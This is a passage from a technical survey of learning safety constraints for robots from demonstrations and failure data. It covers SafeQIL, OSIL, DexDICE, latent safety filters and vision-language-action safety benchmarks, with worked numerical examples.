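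Qadri and colleagues claim that this second kind of transfer also makes the policy too cautious if the first robot is only moderately agile. The braking robot is a counterexample. A robot with worn brakes that starts a metre from the wall can stop without entering the smaller set, so it loses nothing by avoiding that set. The same holds whenever the less agile robot can only do things that the other robot can also do, because it can stay outside its own tube forever, and that tube contains the other robot's.

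One proposal for getting closer to the forbidden region is to infer a constraint from each of several robots and keep only the states that all the inferred sets contain. If two robots differ only in their brakes, the set inferred from the robot with better brakes lies inside the other set, so the overlap is just the smaller set. Other robots add nothing unless they cover places that the robot with better brakes did not.

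They also suggest learning the constraint on features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the braking robot, one such feature is distance to the wall, ignoring speed. A supervisor who sometimes creeps up to the wall shows that every positive distance can be safe, so the inferred forbidden set shrinks to the wall itself. The learned constraint then transfers to a robot with any brakes, but someone has to know which features to leave out.

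### A barrier trained on inferred labels

The tube is more useful than the forbidden region for training a control barrier function. At every state where the barrier is non-negative, some control has to satisfy the barrier condition. Training labels based on the forbidden region alone would mark the state at 0.4 metres and 2 m/s as safe. Even full braking cannot prevent a crash from that state, so no barrier could satisfy both the label and the condition.

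Yang and Sibai's 2025 method, which they compared with the older barriers, starts by inferring a constraint with Kim and colleagues' game. The inner part of the game trains a policy to maximise a known reward under the current constraint, and the outer part trains a classifier to separate that policy's states from the supervisor's. The classifier then labels simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, and a neural barrier learns from these labels.

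This ties the unsafe labels more closely to what the supervisor gave up than marking the edge of the data does. The learner seeks reward, so the labels fall mainly on rewarding places that the supervisor avoided. The barrier can also correct any later policy, whereas the policy from the inner step works only for its own task. But the barrier inherits every error of the classifier, so it will keep the robot out of a safe place that is rewarding for the learner if the supervisor happened not to use it.

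### SafeQIL: caution without a constraint model

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticize the neural methods for scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps, and they do not try to recover the constraint. If each of 200 steps has a score of 0.99, the product is about 0.13, so a trajectory in which every step looks almost certainly allowed is scored as mostly forbidden. The opposite error can also occur. A step with a score of 0.5 halves the weight of a trajectory, but an extra reward of 0.7 offsets this, since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. A policy may therefore cross a doubtful state to reach a higher reward beyond it.

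Their method, SafeQIL, judges individual controls by *Q-values*. The value $Q(x,u)$ is the discounted total reward that the robot expects if it applies $u$ in $x$ and then follows its policy. A discriminator estimates the probability $I(x)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and the reward for a step is a mixture:

$$R = I(x)\,r_d(x,u) + \big(1 - I(x)\big)\,r_s(x)$$

Here $r_d$ is the ordinary reward for the task, and $r_s \le 0$ is a penalty for being in an unfamiliar state. A robot that has drifted into unfamiliar states still has a reason to return, because it earns the task reward again once it does. The trajectory score gives no such incentive, because one bad step lowers the score of the whole run.

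The penalty alone may be too weak, so SafeQIL also limits the values of unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds the closest demonstrated state and treats the value of the demonstrated control there as a ceiling:

$$Q(x,u) \le r_d(x_D,u_D) + \gamma\, Q(x'_D,u'_D)$$

The pair $(x_D,u_D)$ is the closest demonstrated step, and $(x'_D,u'_D)$ is the step after it. Training penalises only values above the ceiling.

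Suppose a supervisor earns a reward of 10 on the tenth step of a detour, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value at the start of the detour is $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9. A shortcut begins in an unfamiliar state next to it, spends two steps in unfamiliar states at a penalty of 1 each and collects the 10 on its third step. Its value is

$$-1 - 0.9 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 6.2.$$

The one step needed to reach the shortcut reduces its value to 5.6. This is still more than the 3.9 for following the supervisor, so a robot with only the penalty would take the shortcut. The ceiling lowers the shortcut's value to 3.9, or 3.5 counting the step to reach it, so the robot follows the supervisor.

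Papadopoulos and Vouros give a proof that unfamiliar states satisfy the ceiling automatically if the discriminator outputs only yes or no. The shortcut is a counterexample, because they overlook that a policy can leave the demonstrated path and rejoin it much nearer the goal. This does not stop the algorithm from working, since it imposes the ceiling anyway, but the ceiling is then an added assumption that no shortcut is worth taking rather than a fact about the rewards.

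The ceiling prevents an accident if the shortcut crosses the forbidden region, but it makes the robot give up reward needlessly if the supervisor never thought of the shortcut. The demonstrations do not show which is true. The choice of distance measure also matters, because the closest demonstrated state may be on the other side of a wall and have a value that is much too high or too low.

Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL performed well against imitation learning and inverse constrained reinforcement learning on benchmark tasks with increasingly complex constraints. SafeQIL still learns partly from the robot's own runs, so the robot has to enter some unfamiliar states during training before the ceiling can lower their values and make them less attractive.

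## Adding examples of failure, 2022 to 2026

Most methods for inferring constraints need the learner to try the forbidden route, at least in a simulator. If a recording of forbidden behaviour already exists, the learner can use that instead. Even one such recording rules out candidate safe regions that safe demonstrations cannot, because any candidate that contains every state in the recording is wrong.

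How much a recording adds depends on its label. A person may label a whole run as bad or mark the individual images that show a failure.

### A bad run and the steps in it

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of recorded drives in which someone runs a red light. The learner receives a small set of these *non-preferred* drives and a large *union* set of unlabelled drives. The driver reaches the destination efficiently in both sets, but the drives in the union set break the rules to varying degrees. The learner works *offline*, so it cannot try out actions, and it receives no rewards or costs.

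The label on a bad run doesn't show which steps made it bad, just as a more efficient path that the demonstrator didn't take doesn't show which of its cells are forbidden. SafeMIL, from 2025, treats this as *multiple-instance learning*, the problem of learning about individual examples from labels on groups.

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, works with visit frequencies. As Burnwal and colleagues explain, it estimates how often a low-cost policy would visit each state, assuming that every union run is either low-cost or high-cost. Let $\alpha$ be the share of bad runs in the union, and let $d_U$, $d_N$ and $d_S$ be the visit frequencies in the union, the bad runs and the safe runs. Under that assumption,

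$$d_U = \alpha\, d_N + (1-\alpha)\, d_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_S = \frac{d_U - \alpha\, d_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose half of the union runs are bad and spend 60% of their time on a forbidden shortcut, while the union spends 30% of its time there. The safe runs then spend $(0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.6)/0.5 = 0$ of their time on the shortcut, so a policy that copies $d_S$ avoids it. But if the other runs also cut across a corner of the shortcut, for 10% of their time, the union figure is 35% and the formula gives $d_S = 10\%$. The learner then copies this milder violation as safe behaviour. Using $\alpha = 0.4$ instead of 0.5 in the first case causes a similar error, because the formula again gives 10%.

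### Comparing runs in pairs

OSIL drops the assumption that there are only two kinds of run. It trains a network $c(x,u)$, with values between 0 and 1, so that a bad run usually has a higher total cost than a union run. If $C(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)$ is the total for a run, the model's probability that the bad run $\tau_N$ is costlier than the union run $\tau_U$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}},$$

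and training minimises $-\log p$. The slope of this loss shows how the method spreads blame. Apart from discounting, each update pushes up the cost of every step in the bad run and pushes down the cost of every step in the union run, with the same strength.

In a 100-step drive that differs from ordinary drives only in the five steps where the car crosses on red, the other 95 steps resemble steps in the union, so their upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. The five steps on red mostly receive upward pushes, even if a tenth of the union drives also cross on red. But if all the bad drives were recorded at night and most of the union by day, darkness also receives upward pushes, and adding more bad drives at night would not correct this.

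A second part of the loss gives nearby steps of the same run similar internal representations, which tends to spread blame for a violation to the steps just before and after it. Removing this part of the loss made the learned policies less safe.

The policy then copies the union runs, with a penalty for the total cost the model predicts from the starting states. The penalty's weight grows when the policy's controls appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones.

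Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with areas to avoid. OSIL was about as safe as a constrained policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and by their summary measure it beat the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning in most tasks, which they attribute to its assumption about the union. On one navigation task, they reduced the number of bad runs in the data from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL still did better than the other methods, but its results got worse with each reduction because the remaining runs covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour.

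### A careful supervisor and a fast one

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, avoid the question of blame by labelling different runs. Their learner receives 10 runs that are safe but may be slow, 10 that are fast but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set. If $d$ is the learner's visit frequency over states and controls, $d_P$ that of the fast supervisor and $d_S$ that of the careful one, the aim is

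$$\min_d\; D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d_S).$$

The robot should imitate the fast supervisor as closely as it can while doing only things the careful supervisor also does. How often the careful supervisor does them doesn't matter, so the robot need not copy her slowness.

To estimate $\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to tell the careful runs from the unlabelled ones, and they accept every state-control pair that scores above a threshold. The threshold rejects the lowest-scoring 1% of the careful supervisor's steps. They prove that an ideal policy confined to the accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region under certain conditions, including that the careful supervisor's support is safe and that the classifier's error is limited. The policy they actually train spreads some probability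 over all controls, so it can't be confined in this way, and they say that the guarantee doesn't cover it.

DexDICE met the cost limit in 31 of 38 simulated tasks, and in 19 it earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. A variant that also matches the frequency of the careful supervisor's actions met the limit in 32 tasks but earned less reward on average in all three groups of tasks. The support constraint therefore mainly improved performance rather than safety.

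One person also steered a wheeled robot around two obstacles with a joystick in 114 recorded runs. Here, a violation means the robot is too close to an obstacle.

| Training method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs only | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Cloning the fast runs after removing steps that look unsafe | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
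| Matching visit frequencies | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The first row shows the usual drift of a cloned policy. DexDICE had no violations in ten trials, which is promising but still compatible with a true violation rate of one trial in four.

DexDICE uses the unsafe recordings only as examples of speed. The careful runs alone determine where the robot may go, so the method still forbids harmless behaviour that the careful supervisor never showed.

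### Failure labels on images

A person can look at an image and label whether a bag has spilled its contents, which avoids having to write a constraint over pixels. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used such labels to build *latent safety filters*. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the learned parts of such a filter:

- an encoder, which compresses the camera image into a latent state $z$;
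- a *world model* $f$, which predicts the next latent state $z' = f(z,u)$ from the current one and a control;
- a failure classifier $m$, with $m(z) \le 0$ if the image shows a failure and $m(z) > 0$ otherwise.

The classifier alone would raise the alarm too late, since a bag that has started to tip may look fine until it spills. The filter therefore also learns a value $V(z)$, the lowest margin the robot will reach from $z$ on if it does its best to stay safe. This value satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

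$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, m(z),\; \max_u V\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\}$$

The maximum picks the safest control, and the minimum records the worst moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a robot could offset a spill by doing well later. Here, nothing can raise the value after a failure. The states with a negative value form the backward reachable tube, as far as the world model is right about them.

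The equation can have many solutions, so in practice the learner solves a discounted version, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, that has only one:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,m(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, m(z),\; \max_u V\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\}$$

Suppose there are three states. In $A$ the bag is upright, in $B$ it has tipped past its balance point but nothing has spilled, and in $C$ it has spilled. The classifier gives $m(A) = m(B) = 1$ and $m(C) = -1$. From $A$ the robot can hold still and stay in $A$, or tilt and reach $B$. From $B$ every control leads to $C$, and from $C$ there is no way back. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

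$$\begin{aligned} V(C) &= 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1,\\ V(B) &= 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \min\{1, -1\} = -0.8,\\ V(A) &= 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \min\{1, 1\} = 1. \end{aligned}$$

The classifier rates $A$ and $B$ the same, but the value function separates them.

The filter predicts where the policy's proposed control would lead, and overrides it if the predicted value is at or below a threshold $\delta$:

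$$u = \begin{cases} \hat\pi(z) & \text{if } V\big(f(z, \hat\pi(z))\big) > \delta,\\ \arg\max_{u'} V\big(f(z,u')\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 0$, the filter lets the robot hold still in $A$ but blocks the tilt. It leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a control barrier function makes small corrections.

Discounting can make the filter classify a state as safe even though a spill is certain. If the spill is $k$ steps away, the value in this example is $1 - 2 \times 0.9^k$, which is positive from $k = 7$ on. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 means the problem starts at 69 steps instead, and a threshold above zero also helps.

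Reinforcement learning finds $V$ and the fallback control by running the world model, which researchers call training "in imagination", so the robot breaks nothing while it learns the filter. The failures have to happen earlier, when someone collects images for the classifier.

### A hot pan that looks like a cold one

A filter that works from images can only avoid failures that the images show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a Franka robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C, and the safe response is to lift the pan. They trained one filter on ordinary colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. For both filters, they used an infrared camera to label failures.

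In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17. The colour-only filter's value fell, often well before the wax was too hot, but its fallback control left the pan where it was. Its world model could not represent that lifting cools the wax, and in 14.9% of test sequences it predicted a failure where there was none. If every control seems to lead to the same failure, the maximum in the Bellman equation does not favour lifting.

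Ordinary accuracy partly hid the problem. A simple classifier on the colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, compared with 97% for infrared. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the label each image removes,

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label and $H$ the entropy. This was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared. Because most images are safe, a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe".

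Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The new world model receives colour images but must reconstruct both colour and infrared images, so it has to learn how lifting affects temperature. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though on average earlier than necessary, because it still couldn't measure how hot the wax was.

Training could not fix a second case, in which the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour-only model recognised a spill once it had happened, but it had given over half of the movements that caused spills a spill probability below 0.2. Kim and colleagues lowered the alarm thresholds until each filter was expected to miss about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only filter and one with a touch sensor both let 14% of the pours through. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless,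 the touch-sensor filter allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%, so calibration had made the colour-only filter less dangerous but left it refusing most harmless pours.

### A constraint given as a picture

A filter with one failure classifier has one fixed constraint. AnySafe lets the user choose the constraint while the robot is running, by showing it an image of what should not happen. It replaces the classifier with a comparison:

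$$m(z; z_c) = -\operatorname{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c)$$

Here $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image. The tilde marks a state that has passed through a further network, which keeps only the features relevant to failure, and $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$, which is calibrated on image pairs that a person has judged similar or not. During training, the method picks random images from the world model's data as constraints, so the value function learns to handle many constraints.

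A person steered a Franka arm to sweep chocolates on a table with a brush, and the constraint images showed chocolates in places where they shouldn't go. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps aimed at such places. With the filter on, the chocolates were inside the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of states. Three ordinary filters, each trained for one region, did worse because they could not represent regions between those three.

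No accident has to happen in the training runs, because a chocolate in the wrong corner is a failure only because the user has decided so. But the method handles only images like those in the world model's training data, so somebody would first have to break a vase before a user could forbid broken vases. An image can also be interpreted in more than one way. A chocolate in the left corner could mean that chocolates may not go there, or that nothing may, including the brush. The researchers settled this in advance by training the feature network on the positions of the objects. In a simulated driving task, the filter classified 8% of unsafe states as safe with that network and 48% without it.

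### When the world model is wrong

The value function inherits the errors of the world model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that some earlier warning signals can miss such errors. In its simulated example, a car enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe, an earlier filter, trains several predictors and treats states where they disagree as unsafe. None of the predictors had seen the slippery area, and they all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi, another filter, checks whether the value function is consistent with its later estimates. Those estimates came from the same wrong model, so the check detected no error and the car crashed.

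Cao and Bansal compare the prediction with what the camera then shows. The error at time $t$ is the distance between the predicted and the observed latent state,

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|.$$

From recent errors, their filter computes a radius $q$ and uses the lowest value within it:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

If the predictions are accurate, $q$ is small and the filter behaves as before, but when they go wrong, $q$ grows and the filter takes over earlier. An upper limit keeps $q$ from reaching meaningless latent states. A setting moves by 0.04 towards caution after each step in which the error exceeds $q$, and by 0.01 the other way after each step in which it doesn't. These changes balance when the error exceeds $q$ in 20% of steps, which is the target.

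They proved a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is weak for short runs. With the settings of their robot experiment and a run of 100 steps, about seven seconds, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 62% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. They note that the method offers no formal safety guarantee.

In that experiment, a Franka arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the filters had to stop throws that would miss. The comparison used 480 runs, half of them replays of failed throws. When the researchers jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the original latent filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

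The method reacts to prediction errors after they occur. The filter therefore has time to act if a car starts to slide well before an obstacle, but not if the first error is the collision itself.

### When the same action can end in two ways

Even an accurate world model may be unable to narrow a movement down to one outcome. When a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, the egg may land well or flip over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The usual filter averages the values of the possible outcomes. If a movement ends at a value of 1 in nine cases out of ten and at $-1$ in the tenth, the average is 0.8 and the filter accepts the movement.

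Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the worst plausible outcome instead:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, m(z),\; \max_u\; \min_{f^d \in \mathcal F(z,u)}\; \mathbb E_{z' \sim f^d}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\}$$

The set $\mathcal F(z,u)$ contains alternative predictions for the same state and control. If the set were too large, every action would look fatal, so each alternative must stay close to the world model's prediction and lead to latent states that resemble the training data. Calibration on held-out runs sets both limits.

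In a simulation where random disturbances pushed a car sideways, the car failed in 21.8% of test runs with the average-based filter and 2.1% with the robust filter. Taking the worst of ten random predictions gave a failure rate of 3.4% but misclassified 16.2% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 2.3% for the robust filter. On a real Franka arm, the robust filter lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy also used the pessimistic predictions to choose among several actions proposed by a policy, which raised the policy's success rate from 35% to 70%.

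Requiring outcomes to resemble the training data keeps the filter from guarding against implausible ones, but it also excludes real outcomes that are missing from the data. If no egg flipped during data collection, the filter is unlikely to account for a flip.

### Measuring over-caution

A filter can avoid every failure by refusing every action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much a filter must refuse because of its latent representation. They sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and controls. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

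Suppose one cell holds 40 safe transitions, another holds 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third holds 10 safe and 20 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the last two cells to refuse all 21 unsafe transitions. This also refuses 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. The general proof counts transitions in the same way. The overlap is not a strict limit for a trained classifier, because it can separate transitions within a cell.

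In their simulated test, a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that is visible in the camera images. They compared three ways to use the failure labels and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of the hazards.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of the finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
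| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The world model had discarded the block, although the images showed it. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position always fell into the same cell, so no classifier built on the world model's representation could reliably tell them apart. The result comes from one maze and one world model, but it suggests that a representation trained to predict may be a poor basis for judging safety.

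### Do recorded failures cover the real ones?

The robots in these experiments did little damage when they failed. They overheated wax, spilled rice and threw tomatoes on the floor. For the tomato task, Cao and Bansal recorded 150 failed throws and 350 successful ones by remote control. For a simulated task in which an arm must not topple a vase, they generated 1,286 failures. Nobody could ethically record 150 cases of an arm hitting a person. Waiting for real accidents takes too long, because a robot that fails once in a thousand runs needs about 150,000 runs to produce 150 failures, and each failure causes harm.

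A simulator removes the danger and most of the cost, but it produces only the failures that its physics and its designers allow for. For example, a simulated egg will not slip on an oily spatula unless someone has modeled the oil.

Staged failures happen in the real world, but a person who misses the bin on purpose may miss it differently from a policy that has drifted. This matters less for the failure classifier, because a tomato on the floor looks much the same however it got there. It matters more for the value function, which has to recognise the events that lead up to the failure. The jerked throws and late images suggest that it may not recognise them, because filters trained on the 150 recorded failures missed many throws that failed in a new way, even though the outcome was the same.

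Calibration does not solve this, because its guarantee is an average over the kinds of failure in the calibration set. In the maze, the filter on the finished world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. If half of the hazards in use involved the block, the filter would accept about 8% of all hazards, four times the intended rate. Mootz and colleagues state that the calibration hazards must be exchangeable with those met in use. Staged failures meet this condition only if the person staging them gets both the kinds and their proportions right.

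For failures that occur in normal use, a method from Good and Turing estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of recorded failures whose kind has occurred exactly once. If 12 of 150 recorded failures are the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 8%. The calculation is meaningless for staged failures, because the person staging them chooses how often each kind occurs. If she stages three kinds 50 times each, the estimate is zero only because she repeated each kind.

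A filter could cover the kinds of failure missing from its examples by treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous, as detectors trained without failures do. UNISafe combines this rule with a failure classifier. In the vase task with a mismatched world model, it had the fewest failures of any filter, but it often classified harmless states as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled before it could put anything on the shelf.

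## Large robot policies trained on successful demonstrations, 2024 to 2026

Developers of vision-language-action models train on many more demonstrations, in many more scenes, than the experiments described so far used, so that the policy encounters fewer unfamiliar situations. They start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to copy robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, from 2024, divides the range of each number in a control into bins and predicts the bins one after another, as a language model predicts words. The model named $\pi_0$, from the same year, turns random noise into a short sequence of controls. Its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, also predicts which subtask comes next.

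Large robot policies are still trained mostly by behaviour cloning, but varied demonstrations can add evidence that repeats of the same scene cannot. If a task is demonstrated with a bottle in a hundred different places, and the path always bends around it, a network can learn to associate the bottle with the bend even though no recording contains a collision.

### Nearly twenty thousand demonstrations without a collision

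The June 2026 benchmark *LIBERO-Safety* tests this in simulation with 19,664 demonstrations of 40 tasks. For each task, a person specifies only a few gripper poses relative to the object, such as where to grasp it and where to put it down. A planner called CuRobo, which knows the shape and position of every obstacle, then computes a path between them that satisfies

$$\mathcal{A}(x(t)) \cap \mathcal{O} = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,T].$$

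Here $\mathcal{A}(x(t))$ is the space that the robot and any object it holds occupy at time $t$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the space that the obstacles occupy. Each pose has five variants, and the software picks one at random at each stage, so a four-stage task has $5^4 = 625$ combinations, not counting changes to the scene. The team generated 500 paths per task, and people then removed the few that failed a check of the task and its safety constraints. The assumption that demonstrations are safe holds here about as well as it can in practice.

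The team trained eight models on this data by behaviour cloning and tested them at three levels of difficulty, keeping the hardest level out of the training data. A run succeeds only if the robot completes the task without breaking a constraint, and any violation ends the run. The table gives success rates at the hardest level, and each column covers tests that include something absent from the demonstrations.

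| Model | Object in a new orientation | Reworded instruction, working with a person | New obstacle on the table | New hand-held obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.3% | 68.7% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| $\pi_0$ | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 35.3% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 10.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 16.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
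| GR00T N1.5 | 13.3% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 19.3% | 73.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

New obstacle shapes lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate only slightly. It succeeded in 58.0% and 62.7% of the tabletop runs at the two levels it had trained on, and in 56.7% with the new shapes. New object orientations were much harder, and its success rate at grasping fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3%. "New" means absent from these demonstrations, but the earlier training data may have contained similar objects.

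With the hand-held obstacles, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 51.3% of runs, collided in 10.0%, and failed without colliding in the other 38.7%. The team describes robots that stopped, wavered until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. As with early stopping on the Pusher table, stalling may account for part of the low collision rate.

### Ten times as many demonstrations

With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided with the hand-held obstacles in 12.7% of runs. The planner, given the exact geometry, never collided and completed 87.0% of runs. So the tasks can be done without collisions, although the planner did not have to work from camera images.

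Five tasks, ten trials per task and three random seeds make 150 runs, so 12.7% and 10.0% correspond to about 19 and 15 collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%, which is stronger evidence that more demonstrations help. But even if every further tenfold increase in demonstrations cut the rate by the same proportion, OpenVLA-OFT would need between four and five more such increases, or roughly twenty million demonstrations per task, to get below 1%. Two data points cannot establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect that more demonstrations alone will eliminate the remaining collisions.

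The content of the demonstrations mattered far more. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 60.3% of runs on safety-critical tasks and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. Without any training on the tasks, the rates were 75.7% and 80.3%. The models learned most of their avoidance from demonstrations in which a supervisor went around obstacles, and constraint inference uses the same kind of evidence.

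The team then removed all the obstacles from the tabletop tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ moved directly to the target instead of following the curved paths across the empty table, which suggests that the obstacles had caused the detours and that the model had not memorised the paths. The team shows this with an example and gives no success rate. The test also doesn't show which other things the model would avoid. It may have learned to go around objects that resemble the training obstacles without learning anything about a hot surface or a taut cable.

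The policy also avoids collisions less reliably in some layouts than in others. When the researchers rearranged the objects at the easiest tabletop level, the collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. The success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, so measuring success alone would have missed most of this change.

The team lists the lack of unsafe trajectories as a limitation of the training data and suggests annotating unsafe events in detail as future work. Such labels might help because the cloning loss doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, no matter how many safe demonstrations are in the data.

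### Successful runs that break a rule

Most benchmarks for these models check only whether the robot reached the goal. SafeVLA-Bench (Fan and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) leaves the tasks of two such benchmarks unchanged and scores each run afterwards with temporal-logic rules, including the tilt rule for a carried cup. The rules fall into eight families.

| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact between arm and furniture | 200 N |
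| Contact between held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Any other recorded contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
| Downward slip of a grasped object | 2 cm |
| Torque at a joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | none allowed |

Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet these 15 broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of *successful* runs broke a rule, depending on the policy.

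Policies with higher success rates were not reliably safer. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy completed more runs in which it had also broken a rule.

The number of runs counted as unsafe depends heavily on the limits. Fan and colleagues took the 200 N limit from an international standard for robots that work beside people, but these scenes contain no people. The next table shows averages over all policies.

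| Limits | Unsafe tabletop runs | Unsafe kitchen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| Default, 200 N | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| Contact force 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| 500 N, with displacement, tilt and torque also relaxed | 5.1% | 18.2% |

Many of the force violations were also very short. On LIBERO, the typical one lasted one 50-millisecond control step, and the simulator does not estimate such short peaks reliably. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two consecutive steps, the fifteen tabletop policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of runs, and 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs were still unsafe. Displaced objects are harder to dismiss as simulation errors, because an object the robot pushed usually stayed out of place for at least two seconds.

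In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between ability and safety. They built 66 simulated scenarios around hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and table edges, and sorted each run by whether it succeeded and whether it was safe.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
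| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The strongest of the four policies was also the safest, and doing less did not make the weakest one safer. More than half of ACT's failures were unsafe. These findings need not conflict with the kitchen results. A clumsy policy hits things because it cannot control the arm, so better control helps at first. But if the learned way of doing a task includes pushing hard against a cabinet, a more capable policy will push that hard more consistently.

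Lyu and colleagues also changed the scenes, the camera images and the instructions. Rewording the instructions in ordinary ways did little harm, but tighter layouts and poorer images made the runs much riskier. For some image changes, measured risk rose before the success rate fell much. In one run, the robot lifted a pot as instructed but spent 62% of the time inside the warning margin of some hazard or beyond it.

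### Whether the demonstrations were safe

These benchmark scores show that policies committed violations, but not whether they did so by drifting from their demonstrations or by copying them. If a cloned policy pushes a neighbouring bowl in 15% of its runs, it may be making errors, or its demonstrators may have pushed the bowl in 15% of theirs. In the second case, the assumption that the demonstrations are safe is false.

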